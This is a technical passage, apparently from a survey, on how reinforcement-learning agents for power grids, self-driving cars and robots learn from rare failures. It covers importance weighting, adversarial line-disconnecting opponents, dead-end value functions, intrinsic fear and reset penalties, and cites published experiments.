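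An error in the assumed storm rate biases the estimate by the same factor. If storms actually hit the line in one episode out of 2,000, the correct weight is 0.005, and an estimate that uses 0.001 is five times too low. Running more episodes reduces the standard error but doesn't correct this bias. If the designer omits the weights, the agent will estimate the average cost of blackouts at 500 instead of 0.5.

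The altered simulator must also be able to produce every kind of failure that can really happen. Suppose ice causes a blackout in one episode out of 100,000, but the designer, concentrating on storms, makes ice blackouts a hundred times rarer in the simulator. Each one then has a weight of 100. The estimate is still right on average, but almost every actual run contains no ice blackouts and gives an estimate that is too low.

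Long episodes are also a problem because an episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If every step of a week-long grid scenario had a weight of 1.01, the episode's weight would be about 500 million, and a handful of episodes would determine the result. Altering only a few steps is safer.

### Raising the rate of outside events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built the weights into the update that an agent makes at each step. Their method covers events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a broken cable or a gust of wind. At each step, such an event occurs with a known probability $\varepsilon$. The simulator uses a different probability, $\hat\varepsilon$, and the agent multiplies its usual target by a weight:

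$$y = w\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the rare event occurs,}\\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm itself chooses $\hat\varepsilon$, the probability that the simulator produces the rare event. It starts with $\hat\varepsilon$ at one half. For each state, it keeps separate running estimates of how much the rare event and everything else contribute to the state's value, and sets $\hat\varepsilon$ to the rare event's share of the total. If the event accounts for a third of the value, the simulator produces it on a third of the visits to that state, however rare it is in reality.

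Frank and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary learner on small random test problems where a rare event occurred on average once in 1,000 steps. They gave the ordinary learner 2,300 steps for every step of their own method. Each set of 2,300 steps had a 90 per cent chance of including at least one rare event, but the ordinary learner was still less accurate.

The larger test used a telecommunications network that linked ten cities by nine cables, with no spare routes. Each cable broke about once in four years and stayed out of service for about twelve hours, during which undelivered traffic brought heavy penalties. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about one break per cable every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the ordinary learner's estimate fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. The agent was only estimating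 the value of a fixed building policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help an agent that was still changing its policy.

A lightning strike on a power line fits this model well, but an overload does not, because its probability depends on how the agent has arranged the grid.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

If the failures come from the agent's own weaknesses, the designer can't make them more common by raising a single rate, and someone has to find the dangerous situations first.

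Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. A competent agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used records from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often. The predictor also received a number showing how far the agent's training had progressed. This method works only if the earlier versions failed in situations similar to those in which the final version still fails.

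To find a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues tested this method on the humanoid and a simulated racing car, with five trained agents for each. The racing car typically hit a wall after 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the humanoid fell after 33 instead of 110,000. They reported typical reductions of 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

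The program accepts each random start with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, which gives the failure-rate estimate the lowest variance if the predictions are right. For example, it accepts a start with a predicted risk of 1 per cent one time in 10, and a start with a predicted risk of 0.01 per cent one time in 100. To estimate the failure rate, it again weights the results, dividing each by its start's acceptance probability, and then rescales the total.

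This method needed 750 episodes for the car instead of 11,000, and 15,000 for the humanoid instead of 510,000, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. The savings are much smaller than in the search because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

A bad prediction makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted risk is above zero for every dangerous starting state. If the predicted risk for one of these states is much too low, an estimate from a limited number of episodes will often be too low as well.

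Uesato and colleagues suggested feeding the failures back into training, but kept their agents fixed during these experiments. They had already trained the racing car, without applying any weights, on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. This alone had cut its failure rate on ordinary tracks about twentyfold.

### Leaving out the uneventful steps

Even in an episode that ends in failure, most steps have little to do with the outcome, so the few informative ones are lost among the rest. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) call this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uninformative steps and connects the remaining ones, so that a crash affects the estimates only for steps that mattered.

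They define a state as uncritical if no choice of action there changes the expected outcome. In practice, they used a rough estimate of the crash risk over the next second. They proved that leaving out uncritical steps does not bias the policy updates. They also showed that keeping fewer steps lowers the variance proportionally, under an assumption they consider valid early in training.

The agent in the experiments controlled the traffic around a self-driving car and tried to expose the car's weaknesses. In a first test, it directed eight nearby vehicles and received a reward of 20 for each crash it caused. An agent that trained on every step learned nothing. The dense version discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps, including every step in four fifths of the episodes, and learned to cause crashes.

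Feng and colleagues used the method to measure how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The other vehicles drove normally except at selected moments, when one of them could make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Because so few moves departed from normal driving, the weights stayed manageable. On 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 310 drives with these moves added, compared with once in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed. The method needed 91,000 drives on average to reach the required precision, while simulating normal traffic needed 190 million.

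They also tested a real car on two tracks, with virtual vehicles inserted into its view of the road. Estimating its crash rate took 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. The tests used simplified models of how other drivers behave, so the estimated crash rate is only as realistic as those models.

One version of the method underestimated the car's crash rate, even though the agent caused more and more crashes during training. In that version, the agent collected its training data by following its own current policy. If such an agent stops trying a move, it never discovers the crashes that move would cause. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous move 1 per cent of the time.

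These changes made the traffic more dangerous but did not change the car. Training cars on the resulting near misses was left to later work. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) takes a related approach to recorded human driving. It scores each moment by how unusual the driver's action was, so that emergency braking ranks high and driving straight ahead ranks low, and uses the scores to select training data.

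Grid agents often use a cruder method to skip uneventful steps. According to Marot and colleagues, the leading teams in the 2020 grid competition used rules such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit. With such a rule, a learned policy makes decisions mainly in the hours when they matter.

### An opponent that disconnects power lines

On a power grid, the obvious event to make more frequent is the loss of a line. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, designed an opponent that disconnects lines, and one track of the 2020 competition used it. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-substation network. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines, and the agent could not reconnect it for four hours.

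The opponent is more likely to attack a heavily loaded line, because losing one is more dangerous. If the choice depended only on loading, the opponent would keep attacking the same few lines. Omnes and colleagues therefore divide each line's current loading by its average loading. A line at 90 per cent of its limit that usually runs at 60 per cent scores 1.5, while a line at its usual level scores 1. The opponent is therefore one and a half times as likely to attack the first line as the second.

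They compared agents from this competition with an agent from an earlier competition, which differed mainly in having no opponent. A score of 0 means an agent did no better than one that never acts, 80 means it completed the scenarios, and the last 20 points are for lower operating costs.

| Agent | Opponent in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
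| binbinchen | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Reconnects lines only | Not trained | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The agent that had not trained against an opponent lost two thirds of its score when it faced one. The other three lost between 14 and 39 per cent, and they also scored higher than the first agent without an opponent. This is encouraging but weak evidence that training with an opponent helps, because the agents differed in much more than their training conditions. Omnes and colleagues say that a single strong agent without opponent training is not enough to settle the question. A fair test would train the same agent twice, once with the opponent and once without.

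Omnes and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to keep a reserve, as the n-1 rule requires. At every step of 24 week-long scenarios, with the opponent switched off, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines in turn and recorded whether anything overloaded. The winner, rl_agent, was clearly the best prepared. Whichever line was disconnected, an overload was less likely under its control than under the simple program that only reconnects lines. The next two agents were hardly better prepared than that program. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two relied on repairing the grid after an attack, which this measure doesn't count. Training against an opponent can therefore teach an agent to prepare for losses, but an agent can also score well against the opponent by reacting quickly.

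In later work, the opponent learned which attacks to make. The adversary in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) learns which line disconnections do the most harm by trying them and observing the effects. It exposed weaknesses in agents that had won earlier competitions, and training against it made agents more robust. Opponents also add variety to recorded scenarios, which never change. Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, trained their agent with an opponent on a grid of five substations, partly to keep the agent from repeatedly meeting the same situations.

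### Whether exaggerated danger teaches the wrong lesson

None of the grid opponents described here comes with weights to correct for the extra failures, so the agent learns the values of a grid that loses a line every day. This could make it too cautious. Suppose a precaution costs 10 a day and prevents a blackout that would cost 5,000 if one particular line fails. If that line really fails once in 1,000 days, the precaution saves an average of 5 a day, which is less than it costs. In training, the opponent disconnects each of the ten lines about once every ten days, so the precaution appears to save 500 a day.

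Grid operators might want the precaution anyway. The n-1 rule applies no matter how unlikely a loss is, so an agent trained against frequent losses is closer to that standard than one that weighs each loss by its probability. Following the rule costs money, though, and the competition scores are little help in judging whether the agents were spending too much. Survival was worth 80 points and low cost at most 20, and Marot and colleagues report that no agent earned those 20 in the 2020 competition.

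The agent may also learn to beat only one opponent. Omnes and colleagues randomized the time and target of each attack so that competitors could not predict them. In theory, an agent that can withstand the worst possible opponent can withstand all others, but training against a fixed opponent does not guarantee this. The agents in the table were scored against the same opponent they had trained against, and the check on their reserves used the same ten lines. In one December scenario, rl_agent survived the loss of a major line at six in the morning by taking 20 actions within four hours, some in combinations too complex for human operators to study easily. It then failed after another attack that Marot and colleagues judged a human could most probably have handled.

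Researchers working on self-driving cars have raised the same objections and tested some remedies. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, argue that constant attacks teach needless caution, since real danger is concentrated in a few moments. Their adversary falsifies what the car observes, but only a limited number of times per episode, and it earns reward only for causing failures such as collisions. It therefore has to learn when an attack will do the most damage. The car earns reward for speed as well as safety, so driving timidly lowers its reward. It trains on both ordinary driving and driving under attack, but stores them in separate memories so that the rare attacks neither get lost among the ordinary experience nor dominate training.

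In the standard test, the car collided in 3.67 per cent of episodes, 46 per cent fewer than with earlier methods. Under constant attacks, which it had not trained on, it succeeded as often as the best existing methods and had 27 per cent fewer collisions. This suggests that it had learned more than how to beat the adversary it trained against, although the attacks were still false observations in a simulator.

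Attacks also need to be plausible. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that when a program alters another vehicle's path to threaten the car, that vehicle tends to drive with unrealistic aggression unless it was already close. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) limits this by penalising the adversary according to how far its traffic departs from normal driving. It also criticises importance sampling for relying on simplified probability models, which can make simulated traffic less realistic. The designer of a grid opponent could likewise penalise it for departing from the pattern of outages in the operator's fault records. The opponent would still cause line losses more often than they occur naturally, but most of them would be realistic.

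## Finding and remembering the decisions that led to failure

Producing more blackouts in training helps only if the agent's updates change how it makes the decision that caused them, which may come well before the game over. In the four-substation example, under Grid2Op's slower protection rules, the grid would keep running for several steps after the first line disconnects. An agent that can only regroup connections would keep acting during those steps but could not prevent the blackout, so its mistake would have come before its last action.

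During those steps the grid is unviable, though it still supplies every customer. The simulator sends no signal when the agent enters such a state.

### How slowly the blame travels back

Suppose an agent makes a mistake, passes through four unviable states and then blacks out. Let a blackout score −1 and everything else 0, with no discounting. Every estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way to its target at each visit.

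One-step updates carry the loss back only one state per blackout, so the estimate for the mistaken action does not change until the fifth blackout. After ten identical blackouts, the estimate is −0.65 for the last unviable state and −0.002 for the mistaken action. The estimate for the last state passes −0.5 after seven blackouts, and the estimate for the mistaken action does so after 47. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a blackout, the agent needs about 470,000 episodes to experience 47 of them. Replaying stored steps reduces the number of episodes needed, because the agent can then make many updates from one blackout.

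The agent can also wait until the episode ends and use the final score as the target for every step. All five estimates then drop to −0.1 after the first blackout and fall below −0.5 after the seventh.

Giving every action in the episode the same blame, including the good ones, adds noise. Suppose faults beyond the agent's control cause blackouts in 30 per cent of episodes, and one particular action raises this to 31 per cent. To measure the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point, the agent would need about 17,000 episodes with the action and as many without it. One-step targets are less noisy because the estimate for the next state already averages over many earlier runs.

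Generalized advantage estimation, described earlier, is a compromise between the two. At the usual settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a temporal-difference error five steps ahead keeps 74 per cent of its weight, but one a day ahead keeps almost none. The agent therefore still depends on the slow chain of updates to learn from a mistake made a day before a blackout.

### A value function that scores only failure

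Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks full of unviable states, which they call dead-ends. Their agent learns the ordinary value function and a second one that uses the scoring from the example above: −1 for a transition into failure, 0 for everything else, and no discounting.

Without a discount factor, every unviable state has a value of exactly −1, however long the collapse takes. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ would give a state that is certain to fail in 100 steps a value of about −0.37, the same as a state with a 37 per cent risk of failing immediately.

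The values also have a direct meaning. If $Q_D(s,a)$ is the correct value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$-Q_D(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

$P_D$ is the probability that the action leads to an unviable state, $F_D$ the probability that it causes failure immediately, and $M_D$ the probability that the system fails later even though the agent does everything right from then on. The sum is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve after this action. The method uses it to limit how often the agent may choose the action:

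$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If an action leads to failure or an unviable state with a probability of at least 80 per cent, the agent may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. This follows from the formula, because $M_D$ cannot be negative.

*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a Microsoft patent application (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), turns the limits into a rule for exploring. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to its limit. For example, if three actions have values of 0, −0.5 and −1, their limits are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the agent picks them with probabilities of two thirds, one third and zero. In a test game, the agent had to cross a bridge, and stepping off it started a fall of random length during which the agent kept choosing actions. With the limits, the agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes,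 while conventional exploration could need millions on shorter bridges.

An agent can learn what to avoid more easily than what to do, because an unviable state leads only to other unviable states or to failure, so its value doesn't depend on the values of healthy states. The agent can therefore learn the values of unviable states accurately while its other estimates are still rough, and the limit still holds if those estimates are not too optimistic.

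The limit is weak against small risks, though. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout, the agent may still choose it 99 per cent of the time, which no grid operator would accept. If every available action is dangerous, the limits on how often each can be chosen can add up to less than 1, so no policy satisfies them all.

The missing discount factor causes another difficulty on a grid. Lines fail at random, so a grid that runs forever will eventually black out under any policy, and every state would have a value of −1. The failure-only value function therefore has to treat a completed scenario as a termination with a score of 0, so that the value gives the risk of a blackout before that deadline. The ordinary value function of an agent meant for continuous operation does not have to do this.

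Estimates of this kind can also make an agent less cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) constructs a boundary between safe and unsafe states because existing safety methods tend to be so cautious that they hinder exploration.

### Unviable states in patient records

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the method to intensive care, where an agent cannot be allowed to experiment on patients. They used the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), of whom 1,881 died. Every four hours, each patient received one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

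One network learned the value function that scores death as −1, and a second learned the one that scores recovery as +1. The program raised a red flag when the first network estimated the lowest achievable risk of death at above 25 per cent and the second estimated the best chance of recovery at below 75 per cent.

In the test data, 12.2 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died raised a red flag 24 hours before the end of the record, compared with 0.6 per cent for survivors. Four hours before the end, the figures were 20.1 and 0.5 per cent. Most of the patients who died had not arrived in a hopeless condition, since 89.3 per cent of them raised no flag in their first eight hours.

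The researchers also aligned the records of 151 patients at their first flag. The estimates for survivors and non-survivors were similar until the flag, and began to fall four to eight hours before it. Afterwards, the survivors' estimates recovered while the non-survivors' collapsed. The networks rated other available treatments as safer than those given.

These findings fit the idea that some patients pass a point of no return hours before death, but they don't prove it. In theory an unviable state has a value of −1, but patients are red-flagged at −0.25, so many of them may still have been treatable. In the records, doctors also sharply increased treatment at about the time the estimates fell. The treatment may have done harm, or the doctors may have increased it because they saw that the patients were getting worse. Fatemi and colleagues left this question to later work and did not ask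 clinicians to check the flagged treatments. In its plain-language account, *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, Microsoft warns against using the method for clinical decisions.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) presents a later version that estimates the distribution of possible outcomes as well as their average, and lets users set how much risk they tolerate. This version gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 per cent.

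### Forty thousand failures on one grid

Most power grid researchers report only their agents' scores and sometimes their survival times, which often don't show how the agents fail. In *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected 39,635 failures by running three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each, on a 118-substation test grid. Each run had different random events, including attacks by an opponent that disconnects lines.

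DoNothing never acts. Senior regroups connections at a substation when a line reaches 95 per cent of its limit. It also reconnects lines and periodically restores the original arrangement. TopoAgent works like Senior but starts looking for a better overall arrangement at 85 per cent. DoNothing failed in 99 per cent of its runs, Senior in 70 per cent and TopoAgent in 69 per cent.

For each failure, Lehna and colleagues compared the grid one step before the end with the grid at the start of the scenario. They reduced thousands of measurements to a few summary figures, such as the number of disconnected lines and the change in demand, then used a standard clustering program to group failures with similar figures. Five groups fitted the data best.

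| Group | Typical grid one step before failure | DoNothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | Connections changed at 5.5 substations | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 3.9 lines out, worst line at 143% of its limit | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Decreased demand | Loads 6% below their starting level on average | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Increased line flows | Largest rise in flows since the start | 7% | 7% | 7% |
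| Increased generation | Some generators far above their starting output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Failures with many disconnected lines dropped from 9,225 under DoNothing to about 1,400 under each of the two active agents, while failures with a changed topology rose from 1,573 to about 7,000. The changed-topology failures came late, after a median of 496 steps, or 1.7 days. The few failures with increased generation came after a median of only half a day.

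The groups don't show that regrouping connections causes blackouts. DoNothing never regroups anything, yet a tenth of its failures landed in the changed-topology group because their other figures were similar. The active agents also intervene mainly when the grid is in trouble, so a failing grid would have many changed connections even if every change had helped. Other groups depend partly on comparing the grid at failure with the grid at the start of the scenario. All scenarios begin at night, when some generators produce almost nothing, which Lehna and colleagues say explains why average output in the increased-generation group appears to rise more than a hundredfold.

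### What a failure predictor can show

Lehna and colleagues then trained several programs to recognise a grid that was about to fail. Half of the 189,563 observations they used came from heavily loaded grids at least six steps from any failure, and the rest came from one, three or five steps before a blackout. The best program, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It identified which of these four classes an observation belonged to 82 per cent of the time, and correctly distinguished survival from failure 87 per cent of the time. It distinguished survival from failure equally well on a separate set of scenarios.

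Five steps are 25 minutes, which would give an operator some time to respond. But that far ahead, the program misclassified a failing grid as a surviving one in 38 per cent of cases. A sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked sound shortly before.

Failing grids would also be much rarer in normal operation than in this sample. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 heavily loaded grids are about to fail, and the program is right 87 per cent of the time both for those grids and for the rest. It would catch about nine of the ten and raise about 129 false alarms.

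Of the predictor's 30 most important inputs, 16 were counts of how long a particular line had been overloaded. Grid2Op's protection disconnects a line when this count gets too high, so the predictor was largely tracking how close lines were to being disconnected. These counts help predict when a line will disconnect, but they reveal little about the cause, because the decision that overloaded the line may have come much earlier.

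The program also does not show whether a grid is already unviable, because it was trained on outcomes under three particular agents. The agent's identity was the 17th most important input. A grid that Senior usually loses might be safe under a better controller. The failure-only value function is meant for this harder problem, because it estimates the risk under the best possible actions.

Researchers can still use the predictor to decide where to look for the causes of failures. Several of its important inputs came from one corner of the grid, and when Lehna and colleagues examined the failures there, they found a single cause for 4,057 of them, about a tenth of the total. The opponent had disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22. The customers behind it then depended on one generator, whose other lines overloaded and disconnected in fewer than three steps. The agents could not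 reduce demand, so they could not keep the grid running after the attack. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest letting agents shed load, which Grid2Op has since made possible.

A researcher could test whether one decision caused a blackout by rerunning the same scenario in a simulator with the same random events and changing only that decision, but neither the clustering nor the predictor involves such a test.

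### How an agent forgets its failures

Even if an agent identifies the decision that led to a failure, it may later forget it. Experience replay often uses a fixed-size memory, so as the agent improves, new, uneventful steps replace the old failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 week-long scenarios fails about once in 20 million steps, so a memory of one million steps contains a failure about 5 per cent of the time.

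*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent that has learned to avoid a failure can later repeat it. An agent that keeps its value estimates in a table would retain the low value of a state it no longer visits. In a neural network, however, learning from safe states also changes the estimates for dangerous ones, and if those rise high enough, the agent repeats the mistake. A large failure penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is stored with the failure and is lost from memory along with it.

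Their simplest example is a player on a hill who earns more reward the higher they stand but falls off if they go too far. A standard agent quickly learned to stay near the top without falling. With further training, it began to walk uphill wherever it was, and fell again. In the cart-and-pole task, the standard agent settled into failing at a constant rate.

The remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that learns to recognise danger. Whenever the agent fails, the program saves the last few states before the failure in a separate memory and never deletes them. It saves the earlier states as safe. The network trains on equal numbers of both and produces a danger score $F(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent then subtracts this score from its usual target $y$:

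$$y^{\text{fear}} = y - \lambda F(s').$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$, unrelated to the earlier uses of the letter, sets the strength of the fear. The agent now loses value when it approaches danger, even if it hasn't failed for a long time.

The number of states saved before each failure mattered. With a short window in the cart-and-pole task, some runs went well and others had many failures. In the bad runs, the danger score rose only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. The warning has to begin before failure becomes unavoidable, so Lipton and colleagues widened the window to 20 moves. They also tried replaying failures more often without the fear signal, but this did not improve on the standard agent.

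On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The agents also earned more reward in all three Atari games tested, but in Seaquest they died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agents had found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the deaths.

The fear signal also changes the task, because the agent now maximises reward minus fear. Lipton and colleagues proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, the agent loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ of reward per step. They used $\lambda = 40$ on the hill, so if the best policy spends one step in 1,000 in the danger zone, the loss is at most 0.04. At one step in 20, the bound is 2, which is useless because the agent can earn at most 1 per step. Operating a grid cheaply often means running lines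 close to their limits, so the best grid policy might well spend that much time near danger.

Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states inflates the fear score further. If one saved state in 100 is dangerous, a state that precedes a failure 1 per cent of the time gets a score of about 0.5, so the agent subtracts 20 from its target instead of 0.4. Some of the saved states may also have been dangerous only for the less skilled early agent that failed there.

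In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), the agent also estimates its fear in a new situation by recalling earlier interactions.

### Consulting old failures before acting

*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) uses stored failures to choose actions during training and leaves the reward unchanged. Its method, Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), is for robots, which fall so often early in training that short, failed episodes dominate their experience. Miao argues that learning from single steps drawn at random makes poor use of this experience because it separates a fall from the movements that led to it.

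FEMA saves the last $K$ steps of every failed episode together. Before each new action, the agent's policy proposes several candidates, usually five or ten. The program looks up stored states that resemble the current one, keeps those with the worst outcomes, and gives each candidate $i$ a score:

$$S_i = D_i - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\rho_i.$$

$D_i$ measures how much the candidate differs from what the robot did before those failures, $\rho_i$ is a network's estimate of the candidate's risk, and $\lambda_{\text{risk}}$ sets the weight of that estimate. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest score.

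Miao added FEMA to three learning algorithms and tested each on four simulated walking robots. FEMA improved sample efficiency, or how much the robot learns from a given amount of experience, by an average of 33 per cent, with gains ranging from 2 to 62 per cent. In one humanoid test, episodes early in training lasted an average of 829 out of a possible 1,000 steps with FEMA and 431 without it. The best rewards also rose in all twelve comparisons, so FEMA did not make the robots too cautious at these settings.

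When Miao let the program match the current state to past failures that were only loosely similar, a hopping robot became overcautious and its best reward fell. When Miao required a very close match, the memory of failures rarely helped and early learning slowed.

A real two-legged robot trained with FEMA climbed a staircase with 10-centimetre steps in about seven seconds. Miao did not try the version without FEMA on the real robot, because it had already done badly when moved to a second simulator.

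These experiments measured how fast robots learn while failures are common. They did not test whether a trained agent returns to old mistakes after millions of safe steps, although a separate store of failures should help with that too. For a grid agent, $K$ would matter as much as the window does for intrinsic fear. If a grid is unviable for longer than $K$ steps before it blacks out, the memory contains no state in which a different action would have helped.

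## Where the agent restarts, and what it never sees after a failure

To learn a better response, an agent that remembers a failure must still return to the same situation and try something else. How often it does so depends largely on where its episodes start.

### Which states the agent practises

Most of the scenarios supplied with the Grid2Op simulator start at midnight, according to the *Environment* page of its documentation. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 500 chance of losing the grid at each step. In 10,000 week-long episodes, it plays the first midnight 10,000 times but reaches the last day only about 315 times. An agent that usually fails within ten hours hardly ever reaches an evening peak. It also gets little practice with a damaged grid, because damage often leads to a game over and the reset then repairs everything.

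Visiting some states more often than others does more harm to a neural network's value estimates than to a table of values. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018) explains that each state counts in the network's training error in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Improving the estimate for one state often worsens the estimate for another, so the estimates for rarely visited states are less accurate.

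The agent never trains on the states that follow a blackout. Its network would still produce a value for a blacked-out grid, but no update has ever corrected that value. The agent may learn to prevent blackouts, but it has no data on how to limit one or restore power. The usual scores don't reveal this gap. For example, *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) measures how many steps the grid survives before a blackout, so nothing that happens afterwards can affect the result.

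### Treating a blackout as a costly restart

A termination sets the future after a blackout to zero. A truncation would use the agent's estimate for the blacked-out grid, which is unreliable because the agent never trains there. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, studied a third treatment, in which the task never ends. A failure moves the system to a starting state $s_0$, the agent pays a cost $c$, and later rewards still count towards the same return. The target at the failure is

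$$y = r - c + \gamma V(s_0).$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V(s_0) = 100$, a failure penalty of $c = 0$ gives a target of 100, the same as for an ordinary step on a healthy grid. At $c = 99$, the target drops to 1, the same as for a termination without a penalty.

A designer could choose a value in between based on how long an outage lasts. If power returns after 40 steps, roughly as in the Balkans in 2024, and the agent earns nothing in the meantime, the healthy grid is 41 steps away instead of one, and the target is $1 + 0.99^{41} \times 100 = 67.2$. This is about 33 lower than without the outage. Termination lowers the target by three times as much, because it is equivalent to the power never returning. The designer would still have to add penalties for damaged equipment and harm to customers.

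The cost also has to do the work that lost future reward does in an episodic task. In the earlier example, safe operation pays 1 per step, and running the lines closer to their limits pays 1.5 but causes a blackout with probability $p$. If the agent always takes the risk, the value in the continuing version is

$$V = 1.5 - pc + \gamma V = 100\,(1.5 - pc).$$

Safe operation is worth 100, so it is the better policy only if the penalty $c$ is greater than $0.5/p$. For $p = 0.0001$, the penalty has to exceed 5,000, whereas 4,901 was enough when the blackout ended the episode. The difference of 99 is the future reward the agent lost when the episode ended. With no penalty, the risky policy is worth 150 even if it blacks out the grid at every step.

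### What resets and their costs do to learning

Wan and colleagues tested this treatment on five simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. They removed the time limits and gave a penalty of 10 each time a robot fell or flipped over and had to be reset. They trained four learning algorithms on this continuing version and on an episodic one, in which the return counted rewards only up to the reset. They then ran each trained policy for 10,000 steps in the continuing version.

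Policies trained on the continuing task got more reward than those trained on the episodic task in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, although some of the differences were within the noise. They also needed more resets in 13. With one algorithm, the humanoid got 8.0 per step after continuing training and 6.2 after episodic training, but it fell 164 times instead of about once. The penalty of 10 per fall averaged only 0.16 per step, too little to offset the higher reward.

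When Wan and colleagues raised the reset penalty from 1 to 100, the number of resets dropped in 15 of the 20 combinations. The same humanoid went from 215 falls to 2, while its reward before subtracting the penalty fell only from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. With another algorithm, however, the higher penalty lowered a four-legged robot's reward from 7.1 to 4.6, and its resets rose from 21 to 29.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset cost is partly a setting to tune, as well as part of the problem definition. This is awkward for a grid designer who would like to set $c$ to the real cost of a blackout, because the algorithm may not then find the policy that is best at that cost.

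In a second group of tasks, the robots were never reset, and most of the algorithms did badly. Adding resets at random moments, regardless of whether the robot had failed, often helped a great deal. In a task where a robot had to get up from the floor, one of the algorithms kept it in a narrow range of poor positions for long periods without resets. A random reset moved it out of that range. A swimming robot instead kept reaching unfamiliar states because its angle could grow without limit, and resets kept it close to where it had started.

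A reset therefore makes learning easier partly because the agent doesn't have to recover from bad states. When Wan and colleagues let the agent decide when to reset, all four algorithms had to deal with fallen positions that an automatic reset would have removed, and they did considerably worse on the humanoid.

Two remedies from episodic tasks also work less well here. Adding a constant to every reward means the agent loses more reward in a terminal blackout, but in a continuing task it keeps collecting the constant after the restart. In the experiments, adding 100 to every reward ruined learning in almost every case. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, which should help an agent look further ahead, made most results worse. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward removed the damage from the constant and reduced the damage from the higher discount factor.

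### Restarting from chosen states

A simulator can save states and start new episodes from them, so the agent doesn't have to wait until it happens to reach a difficult one. It might, for instance, favour states the agent has rarely visited. Under the rule in *Position* (2024), a state that the agent has visited ten times is chosen 100 times as often as one it has visited 1,000 times.

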